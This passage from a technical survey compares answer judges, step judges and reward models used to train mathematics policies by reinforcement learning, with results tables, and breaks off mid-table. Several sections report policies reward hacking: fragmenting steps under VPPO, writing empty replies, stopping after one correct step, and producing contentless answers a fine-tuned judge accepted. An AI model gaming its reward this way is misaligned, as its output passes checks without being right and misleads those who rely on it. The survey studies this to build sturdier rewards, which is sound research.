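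Reinforcement learning can account for much of the improvement. Liu and colleagues found that it raised the average score of a model with no critique training from 66.1 to 68.7 across reward-model benchmarks. Fine-tuning on filtered critiques alone reached 68.8, and the two stages together reached 69.9. For ReasonGRM, an initial round of reinforcement learning raised the RewardBench score from 90.43 to 91.98. Fine-tuning on critiques selected by R* and a final round on hard cases then raised the score only to 92.30.

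### A judge that compares answers without writing a critique

A reference-based judge has an easier task. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) built one that reads the question, the reference answer and the last line of the policy's solution, then gives a one-word verdict with no critique. They wanted to train policies on exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law and economics. Only 45.4% of the questions in their multi-subject set had a single numerical answer that a rule could check, compared with 60.3% in mathematics.

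The training data came from a reinforcement learning run on 40,000 questions, with a 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the judge. A 7-billion-parameter model was then fine-tuned on the large judge's verdicts for four rollouts per question, 160,000 examples in all. The policy was improving during the run, so its rollouts varied in quality and format, which may make the small judge more robust. There were no independent labels for filtering out the large judge's mistakes, so the small judge could learn them.

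The team compared the large judge's verdicts with GPT-4o's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was above 0.86 for mathematics and 0.88 for the other subjects. This is strong agreement, but two language models can make the same mistakes.

The small judge's verdict can serve as a reward of 1 or 0, or its confidence can give a value in between. The soft reward is

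r = p(correct) if the verdict is "correct", and 1 − p(incorrect) if it is "incorrect"

A verdict of "correct" with 70% confidence therefore gives a reward of 0.7, and a verdict of "incorrect" with 60% confidence gives a reward of 0.4. The table shows the accuracy of policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm.

| Source of reward | Mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
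| None (base model) | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Rule checker | 57.2 | 24.2 |
| 72B judge, 1 or 0 | 62.7 | 26.6 |
| 72B judge, soft reward | 62.3 | 30.3 |
| Trained 7B judge, 1 or 0 | 62.5 | 27.3 |
| Trained 7B judge, soft reward | 62.2 | 31.2 |

The small judge did as well as its teacher model. A 7-billion-parameter judge without this training produced a policy that scored only 58.8% in mathematics, so the training closed nearly all of the gap with the teacher. Soft rewards helped less consistently. They added 3.9 points on college subjects with the small judge in this table, but 1.9 with a second algorithm and nothing with a third.

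The 72B model answered 22.6% of the college questions correctly, yet a much smaller policy trained on its verdicts reached 30.3%. A judge that is given the reference answer can grade answers to questions it could not have answered itself.

The comparison with rules is less convincing because the rule checker checked only whether the policy's answer contained the reference text, which is a cruder test than the programs in the previous section use. As the team increased the training set from 20,000 to 100,000 examples, the mathematics score of the policy trained with the small judge rose from 63.4% to 65.0%, while the score of the one trained with rules fell from 58.2% to 51.7%. The score might have fallen because a policy can pass such a check by mentioning several possible answers, but Su and colleagues did not investigate this.

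The evaluation also had a weakness, because the 72B model graded the final policies and the small judge had learned from that same model. Policies trained with either judge had therefore learned from the grader's verdicts or a close copy of them, so exploiting a judge's errors could have raised a policy's test score as well as its reward.

### Writing criteria and voting

DeepSeek-GRM has to score replies to many kinds of request, most of them without a reference answer. It writes its own principles for each request, such as accuracy or clarity, then critiques each reply against them and gives it a score from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues first tested whether principles help. On a hard set of chat questions, GPT-4o as judge scored 76.1 without principles and 75.9 with its own. It reached 77.8 when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct judgments. They concluded that a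 judge needs training to write good principles, and trained theirs with a reward of +1 when it gave the best reply the highest score and −1 when it did not. Without the principles, the trained judge's average across benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5.

The judge can also vote by writing several sets of principles and critiques, after which the developers add up the scores for each reply. They shuffle the replies each time so that their order has less influence. Suppose three samples give reply A scores of 7, 5 and 9 and reply B scores of 6, 8 and 6. Reply A wins by 21 to 20, even though the second sample favored B. Going from one sample to 32 raised the average from 67.9 to 71.0. Using a second, discriminative model to predict which critiques are sound, and keeping only the best 16 of the 32, raised it to 72.8. DeepSeekMath-V2 also includes a check on critiques, in this case of proofs.

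On tasks with objectively correct answers, however, DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8, or 63.2 when it used 32 samples and the second model. A discriminative model built from the same base model and compatible data scored 66.7. The simpler model was therefore more accurate on reasoning tasks, and it took far less compute to run. The developers left the use of DeepSeek-GRM as a reward in reinforcement learning to future work.

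### One model that solves and judges

The policy and the judge can also be the same model. Zhang and colleagues mixed correct solutions into their judge's training data and found that learning to solve problems made it a better judge, unless the solutions took up too much of the data. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to judge makes a model better at solving problems.

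At each step, their model attempted a batch of problems and a rule checker labeled each attempt right or wrong. The researchers discarded attempts that were garbled or too long, along with any problem that had no correct attempt. They then selected equal numbers of right and wrong attempts from a variety of problems. The model earned a reward only for judging these attempts correctly. A comparison model also trained for 1,000 steps but earned its reward for solving the problems.

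| Model | Solving accuracy after training to solve | Solving accuracy after training to judge | Judging accuracy before training | Judging accuracy after training to solve | Judging accuracy after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The solving columns show average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, and the judging columns show how well each model judged another model's solutions. Models trained only to judge solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and their solutions were shorter. The 7B model averaged 1,152 tokens per solution when trained to judge, compared with 4,458 when trained to solve. Training to solve barely improved judging in the two smaller models, but in the largest it helped almost as much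 as training to judge. The researchers did not test models above 7 billion parameters, so the difference in judging between the two kinds of training might disappear at larger sizes.

Alternating between the two kinds of training raised solving accuracy to 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%. Duo and colleagues found a similar benefit in a 30-billion-parameter model. They trained it first to judge and then to solve, and it averaged 79.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 76.1% after the same number of training steps on solving alone.

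In both studies, a rule checker with reference answers supplied every reward. The results show that judging is useful practice for a policy, but neither team used the model's own verdicts to reward its solutions. The models in the table had a judging accuracy of 62% to 70%, so many of those rewards would have been wrong.

### The cost of long critiques

Critiques take time to write and vary widely in length. Hong and colleagues used RM-Bench, a difficult test of picking the better of two replies, to compare judges built from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

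| Judge | Tokens per judgment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Short critiques, learned from human examples | 102 | 67.79 |
| Short critiques, learned from model examples | 401 | 67.51 |
| The same model-taught judge with 16 votes | 6,341 | 68.55 |
| Long critiques (Think-RM), fine-tuning only | 3,229 | 75.19 |
| Long critiques (Think-RM), after reinforcement learning | 1,799 | 75.06 |

One long critique gave more accurate judgments than 16 short ones, and reinforcement learning nearly halved the long critique's length with almost no loss of accuracy. The benefit of long critiques depended on the task. In mathematics, Think-RM scored 72.25 and the best short-critique judge scored 60.42. In programming, the scores were 54.68 and 53.61, both close to the 50 expected from guessing. On a more ordinary set of replies, Think-RM scored 1.25 points higher than the judge trained on human examples but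 used about 11 times as many tokens.

In reinforcement learning, the judge has to produce this text at every step. With the 512 rollouts per step that DeepSeek-AI used, a one-word judge generates about 512 tokens per step, while a judge that writes 1,799 tokens per rollout generates about 920,000. Averaging 32 critiques of 400 tokens for each rollout takes about 6.6 million tokens. A judge that compares pairs, as Think-RM does, has 120 possible pairs in a group of 16 rollouts, or 3,840 per step. Hong and colleagues used groups of four when they trained policies, which gives six pairs per group.

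Think-RM's longer critiques did not clearly benefit policies trained for general chat. After correction for reply length, policies trained with Think-RM and with short-critique judges all had win rates between 31.5% and 32% against a standard opponent. The prompts were fairly easy, and the two kinds of judge were about equally accurate on them.

A judge's need for a written critique depends largely on whether it has the reference answer. Su and colleagues got good results from a judge that outputs one word, and TinyV dropped the written analysis from its judge, but both judges had a reference answer to compare with the response. Without one, a judge needs the critique to work through the mathematics.

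## The case for judging the steps: finding where a solution goes wrong

Rule checkers accept solutions that reach the right answer by invalid methods, and so do most answer judges trained on their labels. A policy trained on these verdicts can therefore learn to write more such solutions. The argument for step judges starts from evidence that these solutions are common.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

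*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on final-answer rewards and collected four of its solutions to each of 170 mathematics problems. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics read the solutions and sorted those with right answers but flawed reasoning into six types.

| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
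| Unchecked condition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares the rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes x = 1003 after several confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
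| Harmless error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

The researchers suspected that miracle steps come from memory. To test this, they had the model answer without reasoning and kept its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. The difference fits the memory explanation but does not prove it, since the problems may differ in other ways.

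For larger counts, the team used Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of the annotators. Among solutions with right answers that the annotators had also checked, Gemini caught 295 of 304 flawed ones but wrongly flagged 93 of 555 sound ones, so it overcounts flawed solutions. The annotators themselves found flawed reasoning behind 152 of the model's 403 right answers (38%). Larger models made such errors too. On 32 problems chosen because the small model had never solved them soundly, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 rested on flawed reasoning.

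The team then replaced the answer reward with a judge that reads the whole solution and scores it from 0 to 10 against a rubric written for that problem. This cut the number of miracle steps from 175 to 50. The share of 2024 AIME problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. But Gemini both wrote the rubrics and graded these results. Human graders found a smaller change, with flawed solutions falling from 38% to 33% of those that reached the right answer.

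These results support having a judge read the working, but not necessarily having it score each step. The rubric judge gave one score per solution and detected flawed solutions with an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for the step judge the team tested against it.

### The first wrong step and the decisive step

A policy's written reasoning can also be irrelevant to its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting the reasoning off after each token and making the model answer immediately. If pₖ is the probability of the original answer after k tokens and p_T is its probability after all T tokens, their measure of causal importance is

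CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose there are only four cuts, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Measured in bits, the divergence is 0.53 at the first two cuts and zero at the others, so CIR is about 0.27. If the probability is 0.9 at all four cuts, CIR is zero and the reasoning made no difference.

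A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is complete enough for an outside reader. GPT-4o mini reads the reasoning with the answer removed, once alongside the question and once alone. The score is 1 if the model reaches the same answer both times.

The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle tasks with rule-checked answers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. The team then retrained the model without letting it write any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended low, this version scored about 5 points higher than the one that reasoned, but on the other tasks it scored 18 points lower. The original model had learned to solve some puzzles, such as rotating a matrix, without using the reasoning it wrote. Adding either measure to the reward raised both, with similar accuracy.

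These experiments distinguish two steps that a judge could be asked to find. The first wrong step is the earliest one that is false or does not follow from what came before. The decisive step is the one after which the final answer becomes likely, and even a solution with no wrong step usually has one. In the table's last example, x = −5 is the first wrong step, but the answer does not depend on the sign.

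Cutting off the reasoning at different points can locate the decisive step without human labels, because the probability of the answer jumps at that step. CIR doesn't show where the jump occurs because it averages over the whole chain. But locating the decisive step doesn't show whether it is valid, and in the 16/64 solution the decisive step, crossing out the sixes, is invalid.

Step judges look for the first wrong step, and finding it requires a judgment about the mathematics. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that most researchers stop there because later steps inherit the error, which makes it unclear what would make those steps correct.

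### Scoring a judge on ProcessBench

The usual test is ProcessBench, a set of solutions that various language models wrote to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Each solution has a label that gives its first wrong step or marks it as fully correct. The main score, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, combines two accuracies. If a is the share of wrong solutions in which the judge names the exact first error, and b is the share of correct solutions in which it finds no error, then

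F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

This is the harmonic mean of a and b, whereas the F1 in earlier sections combined precision and recall. A judge that finds the exact first error in 60% of wrong solutions and approves 90% of correct ones scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72, compared with an ordinary average of 0.75. The difference grows as the two accuracies move further apart, and a judge that approves everything scores zero.

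The judge gets credit only for naming the exact step that contains the error. If the error is in step 4 and the judge names step 5, the judge gets no credit, even though an answer-level reward based on that verdict would be right.

### Where step labels come from

Training a step judge usually requires solutions with a label for each step. Human labels are the most trustworthy, but they are slow and expensive to produce. The largest human-labeled set in common use, PRM800K, has about 712,000 step labels on 98,000 solutions. A stronger language model can label the steps instead, but its mistakes then enter the training data. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, GPT-4o correctly identified the first error in only 45% of wrong solutions.

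Another method needs only the reference answer. A model continues the solution K times from the end of a step, and a program checks how many continuations reach the right answer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, describe two ways to turn the results into a label:

soft label = (number of continuations that reach the reference answer) / K

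hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, and 0 otherwise

Both the hard and soft labels measure whether the model can still succeed from a given step, which is different from whether the step is right. Suppose a step contains an arithmetic slip that the model corrects in 20% of continuations. With eight continuations, the chance of at least one correction is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the hard label will usually mark the wrong step as correct. If a step is sound but the problem is so difficult that only 5% of continuations succeed, there is a 66% chance that all eight will fail and the hard label will mark the step as wrong. The soft labels average 0.2 for the wrong step and 0.05 for the sound one, so they rank the wrong step higher.

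Xie and colleagues used seven models to write the continuations and compared the resulting hard labels with human labels. The two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps. A 32-billion-parameter model did no better than a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, perhaps because a stronger model also corrects more of the errors in the steps it continues from.

They then had a second language model read each successful continuation and count it as a failure if it explicitly corrected the step. Agreement rose to between 67% and 71%. This check catches some wrong steps that had passed, but it can't help with sound steps that were mislabelled because all their continuations failed. To address these, the team replaced labels in the judge's training data with the judge's own scores whenever the two differed by more than a set amount. The table compares the three stages, all with discriminative judges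 built on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training labels | First errors found, hardest set (%) | Correct solutions cleared, hardest set (%) | Average F1, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations only | 12.9 | 54.6 | 30.4 |
| Repaired continuations counted as failures | 20.8 | 55.7 | 44.3 |
| Labels also revised during training | 32.9 | 61.9 | 57.4 |
| None (GPT-4o, given instructions only) | 45.2 | 65.6 | 61.9 |

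Jia and colleagues train a judge without labeling individual steps. At each point in a solution, the judge estimates the probability pₜ that an error has already occurred, and training compares a weighted average of these estimates with the correctness of the final answer. The weights are proportional to exp(pₜ/α), so the highest estimates count most. With estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and α = 0.5, the weighted average is 0.67, compared with a plain average of 0.37. When the team used only the highest estimate, the judge stopped distinguishing between steps and gave a useful score only at the end of the solution.

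This method assumes that a right answer means every step was right. The 16/64 solution violates that assumption, as would the 38% of right-answer solutions that annotators found flawed. Judges trained this way learn to locate errors that change the answer, and may learn to overlook those that don't.

### ThinkPRM

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used few labels to build a step judge that writes a critique of every step. They started with models that already reason at length. When simply asked to check a solution, many of these models tried to solve the problem from scratch, repeated themselves or ran out of space. A 14-billion-parameter model failed to give a usable verdict on 13% to 19% of solutions, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed on more than half.

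To make training data, they had a 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write up to four critiques of each solution from PRM800K. They kept a critique only if it met three conditions:

- it gave a verdict on every step;
- every verdict matched the human label;
- it was no longer than 4,096 tokens.

The team stopped at 1,000 critiques, about half of them for correct solutions. The critiques covered roughly 8,100 labeled steps, and only 625 of those steps were wrong. The team then fine-tuned four models to imitate the critiques, without reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the largest model took 4.5 hours on one GPU.

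Like the judge in *Generative Verifiers*, ThinkPRM writes a critique of a solution and then scores the solution by the probability of "yes". ThinkPRM divides this probability by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's F1 from 72.8 to 87.3 on one and from 67.8 to 85.7 on the other. Unusable verdicts fell to 2.3%. The smallest model's F1 rose from about 5 to 76, though much of that gain probably came from the model finishing the task at all. These scores are based on a single yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, so they can't be compared with the first-error scores in the table above.

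ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher than a discriminative judge built from the same 14-billion-parameter model, even though the discriminative judge was trained on all 712,000 labels and ThinkPRM used about 1% as many. ThinkPRM also did better outside mathematics, although it was trained only on mathematical critiques. When each judge chose among several solutions, ThinkPRM's choices were more accurate by 8 points on physics questions and 4.5 points on programming problems. The physics test had only 86 questions, so the 8-point difference there is about seven questions.

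The experiment that bears most directly on step labels compared two ways of filtering critiques. One filter kept the 65,000 critiques whose verdicts matched the human label at every step. The other kept the 128,000 whose verdict on the last step agreed with the correctness of the final answer, regardless of the earlier verdicts. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter judge on each set and used it to guide a search, in which a policy proposes several next steps and the judge decides which to pursue. On 100 competition problems, accuracy was clearly higher with the judge trained on the smaller set, where every step had been checked.

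This is probably because guesses rarely pass the step filter. In the previous section's example, where a model found the real error in 40% of wrong solutions and guessed on the rest, three in seven surviving critiques were guesses. If the model must instead name which of ten steps is wrong, only a tenth of the guesses survive, and they make up 6 of every 46 surviving critiques, or 13%. The step filter still can't check the explanation, so a critique can pass by naming the right step for the wrong reason.

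Khalifa and colleagues also note that ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1, a weakness that calibrated judges are meant to correct. After marking one step wrong, ThinkPRM becomes more likely to mark later steps wrong too, which matters less if only the first error counts. The tests used ThinkPRM to grade existing solutions or to choose among solutions or steps from a fixed policy, but none trained a policy on its scores.

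### Turning a located error into a reward

A wrong solution often contains useful work. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong rollouts and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, these correct steps made up 34% of the solution. The team also restarted the policy from the correct opening steps of its failed attempts at 30 AIME problems. On eight problems that the policy had failed in all 32 attempts, at least one restart reached the right answer.

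An answer reward lowers the probability of every token in a failed attempt, including those in its correct steps. The team's algorithm, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), treats the two parts differently:

1. The final answer is checked. If it is right, every token in the rollout gets a value of 1.
2. If the answer is wrong, a step judge scores each step. The first step to score below 0.8 counts as the first error.
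3. Tokens before the error get a value of 0.5, and the rest get 0.
4. The algorithm averages the token values within each rollout, then averages those results across the group. It subtracts this group mean from each token's value to get the advantage.

For example, a group of four rollouts might contain one that is right and three that are wrong, with correct openings that make up 40%, 20% and 0% of the wrong rollouts' length. The average rewards for the four rollouts are 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the group mean is 0.325. Tokens in the right rollout get an advantage of +0.675, those in the correct openings of the wrong rollouts get +0.175, and those from each error onward get −0.325. If only the final answer were rewarded and the group mean were still subtracted, every token in the three wrong rollouts would get −0.25.

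The algorithm also learns from groups in which every answer is wrong, as long as the judge finds some correct opening steps. But if most answers in the group are right, the mean can exceed 0.5, which gives a correct opening a negative advantage. For its most capable model, the team set these negative advantages to zero.

In the first version of VPPO, the policy learned to exploit the reward. Because it labels its own steps, it could split a long step containing an error into many short ones, so that more of its text fell before the first error and earned a reward. Its solutions became long and fragmented. A revised version withholds the reward from the last part of the correct opening, over a length equal to that of the prompt. This reduced the number of steps, though the method still depends on the policy's own labels.

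The table compares the average accuracy of VPPO on eight mathematics benchmarks with that of GRPO using answer rewards alone and two other methods that use a step judge. One mixes the average step score into the reward for the whole rollout. The other gives a wrong rollout more credit the later its first error comes. Both apply a single number to all the tokens in a rollout.

| Policy | Answer reward only | Average step score mixed in | Credit for a later first error | VPPO |
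|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

VPPO gained 1.4 to 1.9 points over the answer reward, while the other two methods mostly lost accuracy. A step judge can therefore help or hurt depending on how its scores enter the reward. Each VPPO training step took only about 1.1 times as long as one of ordinary GRPO, but its judge was a discriminative model that reads the solution once. A judge that writes 1,000 tokens for each wrong rollout would take far longer.

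VPPO's step judge affects only rollouts with wrong answers, so it does not address the problem at the start of this section. A policy that reaches 1/4 by crossing out the sixes still gets full credit for every token. Penalizing that rollout requires a judge that can lower the reward even when the final answer is right. Proofs have no final answer to check, so the judge has to assess the reasoning itself, and DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained with a judge that reads whole proofs.

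### When policies exploit step judges

DeepSeek-AI's objection to learned rewards applied to step judges as well as answer judges. A step judge also gives the policy more scores to exploit. A policy can add easy steps, leave out difficult ones or change where one step ends and the next begins. An attacker can also search for wording that raises the scores of wrong steps.

Gadetsky and colleagues replied to the objection with a step judge called uPRM, which supported steadier training than a judge trained on human labels. It needs neither step labels nor reference answers. They place a plus sign after each step that might be correct and a minus sign after a possible first error, and then measure how probable a language model finds those marks. If pₜ⁺ and pₜ⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step t, the score for a first error at step j is

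S(j) = log pⱼ⁻ + Σ log pₜ⁺, summed over the steps before j

Suppose the steps of a three-step solution have plus probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. The first error is most likely at step 2, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, compared with 0.10 for step 1 and 0.11 for step 3. The probability of no error is 0.16.

The researchers scored about 13 solutions together, so that the marks on earlier solutions served as examples for later ones. They trained a discriminative judge to choose error positions with high joint scores. A penalty stopped it from choosing the first step, or no error, for nearly every solution. Its F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench ranged from 39.8 to 58.3, 8 to 13 points higher than the same language model achieved when scoring each solution separately. The best judges trained on labels still do better on this test.

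For comparison, the team trained a second judge from the same model on the human labels in PRM800K. They used each judge to train three policies. The reward was close to the lowest step score in the solution, so adding good steps couldn't make up for a bad one. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Answer reward | Judge trained on human labels | uPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
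| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8 (before collapse) | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | Collapsed too early to test | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | Collapsed too early to test | 48.6 (before collapse) |

All three policies learned to exploit the judge trained on human labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B in fewer than 50 training steps. They eventually wrote empty or nearly empty replies, which the judge scored at about 0.65. With uPRM, the two mathematics policies completed all 532 training steps with no sign of reward hacking. Qwen2.5-7B began to exploit uPRM after about 100 training steps by writing one correct opening step of a solution and stopping. When asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, for example, it wrote only that 2n − 7 must equal 3 or −3, and uPRM scored this reply at 0.99.

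The step is correct, so that score is not really a mistake. The reward never required the policy to finish, and even a judge with a perfect ProcessBench score could have given the same reply full marks. Checking the final answer should discourage stopping early, but the researchers added this check for 10% of the training data and the policy still exploited both judges. VPPO checks every answer and gives an unfinished solution at most half the value of a right one, so the policy has less to gain from stopping early.

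To find out why uPRM was harder to exploit, the team trained another judge by ordinary fine-tuning on uPRM's verdicts instead of human labels. Qwen2.5-7B, when trained against this judge, no longer learned to write empty replies, which suggests that the labels mattered more than the training method. However, it learned a new exploit, which was to put the entire solution into one long step.

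## Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

Developers usually choose a judge by its score on a fixed test, such as ProcessBench for step judges. To test an answer judge, researchers collect solutions that language models have already written, have people label each one correct or incorrect, and measure the judge's accuracy, which is the share of its verdicts that match the labels. Its precision and recall show which kind of mistake it makes. Testing takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, where a single run in one of the studies below took about three days on 32 GPUs. However, test accuracy only roughly predicts which judge will train the best policy.

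### Two benchmarks called VerifyBench

Two separate teams have published a benchmark called VerifyBench. Both test reference-based judges.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains questions on mathematics, logic and general reasoning from 41 sources, with solutions from 22 language models. At least two people labeled each solution, and a more experienced annotator settled disagreements. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, so a judge that guesses scores about 50%. The questions are split evenly among four types of answer: numbers, expressions such as equations, multiple-choice options and words.

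The team also built VerifyBench-Hard from solutions that are difficult to judge. Five language models judged about 1.45 million solutions, and the team picked examples on which the models split three to two. The set has 1,000 solutions, and 709 of them are wrong. The team attributes this to a tendency of larger models to accept wrong answers.

The other *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 3,989 questions from university courses and academic competitions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The model QwQ-32B answered all of them, averaging 4,553 tokens per answer, and people labeled 45% of its answers correct. The researchers varied whether the judge saw only the final answer or the whole solution, and whether it could write 8 tokens or about 4,000.

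### What judges score

Several teams have trained small judges for this task. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on 43,204 examples. GPT-4o labeled the solutions twice, and people checked the harder mathematics and the cases where its two labels disagreed. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with more than 1.3 million solutions and discarded the easy ones, on which three general models agreed. The team also had experts study 5,000 labeled examples for common mistakes, such as accepting an unsimplified expression when the question asks for the simplest form, and wrote training examples to correct them. The resulting judge can label a solution invalid if it is cut off, repetitive or a refusal to answer.

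The table gives accuracy on the two sets by Yan and colleagues. The models all date from 2025 or earlier.

| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0 | 33.9 |
| Math-Verify (rule checker) | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1 | 51.5 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 90.0 | 84.6 |
| xVerify-3B | 90.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8 | 84.3 |
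| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9 | 87.9 |
| Rejecting every solution | 50.0 | 70.9 |

On the ordinary set, a general model with only 4 billion parameters scores 92% with the reference answer and 74.4% without it.

Scores on the hard set are harder to interpret. GPT-4o gets 72.6%, but a judge that rejected everything would get 70.9%. The set is also unusually hard for the five models used to select it, because they split three to two on every item. Their average accuracy could therefore hardly exceed 60%, and it was 60.6%. Judges rank differently on the two sets. Qwen3-4B beats CompassVerifier-3B by 2 points on the ordinary set but loses to it by 12 on the hard one.

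Li and colleagues found that trained judges tend to be stricter than general models. When the judges read whole solutions and wrote at most 8 tokens, the trained judge xVerify-8B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B, a general model (90.0% against 83.5%), but accepted fewer of the correct answers (85.5% against 93.7%). The gap in correct answers accepted was largest in mathematics, at 55.8% for xVerify-8B and 92.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

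### Training with judges of different accuracy

Yan and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter policy with five different scorers (Math-Verify, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b) to test whether their benchmark predicts training results. The two most accurate judges clearly improved the policy's scores on mathematics benchmarks, while weaker ones could leave the policy worse than before training. Gupta and Joshi summarize the result as a rough threshold, with judges of 81% accuracy or less making the policy worse and judges of 92% or more improving it.

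In a second experiment, a fixed model wrote 64 solutions to each problem in two training sets, and a judge chose which ones another model would learn to imitate. The model that learned from the choices of gpt-oss-20b, the more accurate judge, did better than the one that learned from those of Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 73% on VerifyBench. The model writing the solutions never trained on the verdicts, so it could not learn the judge's weaknesses.

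No scorer in the experiment had an accuracy between 81% and 92%, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range. It also may not apply to other policies or training data. Math-Verify scores far below it, at 67%, yet many developers have trained good policies with it. Its low score comes mainly from multiple-choice questions and answers in words, where it does little better than guessing. On numerical answers, which are common in mathematics training data, it scores 85.6%.

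A more accurate judge can also bring very little benefit. On the test set that Chen and colleagues built, xVerify-7B scored 97.5% and Math-Verify scored 65.9%. But Gupta and Joshi reported that using xVerify as the reward instead of Math-Verify raised the policy's score by only 0.8 points. Much of the 32-point gap on the test again came from questions that Math-Verify was not built for, and on mathematics alone the gap was about 10 points. A policy can also learn to write its answers in a form that the rule checker accepts, which leaves fewer correct answers that only a better judge would accept.

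### A judge that tested better and trained worse

A judge can improve on a test but become less useful as a reward. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 solutions from each of four datasets used for reinforcement learning in mathematics and had GPT-4o label them. To check GPT-4o, two people labeled 1,000 examples, including some science questions, and agreed closely with it (Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

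The researchers first tested three rule checkers on solutions by a strong 32-billion-parameter model, which gave the precision of about 99% and the average recall of 86% to 93% mentioned earlier. The simplest checker, which mainly compares strings, had the lowest average recall and accepted only 78% of correct answers on the hardest dataset. Math-Verify had the highest average recall. Its recall was lower for stronger models, which solve more of the problems whose complicated answers the rules can fail to match.

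The team added a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to recheck the answers Math-Verify rejected, as in TinyV. The judge was a general reasoning model with no special training. On the test, adding it raised average recall from 93% to 96%, with a precision of 98%. The researchers then used the combined checker to train Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. The policy's average score on six benchmarks was 41.0% before training, 55.0% after training with Math-Verify alone, and 57.3% after training with the combined checker, which took 25.7% longer.

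Next, the team had the small judge write several judgments of each solution in a new set, kept those that matched GPT-4o's labels, and fine-tuned the judge on about 20,000 of them. On the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the judge's precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. The fine-tuned judge raised the combined checker's recall to 97% with no loss of precision.

The fine-tuned judge was better on all of these measures, but it failed in training. The run looked normal for about 450 steps. Then the training reward jumped, while the true reward fell steeply. The team estimated the true reward by having GPT-4o grade solutions to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. The policy had learned to give answers with no mathematical content, and the judge accepted them.

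The team repeated the experiment on a second mathematics dataset, Skywork-OR1, and on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. The table shows average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks for the two mathematics datasets, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, for WebInstruct-Verified.

| Scorer | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
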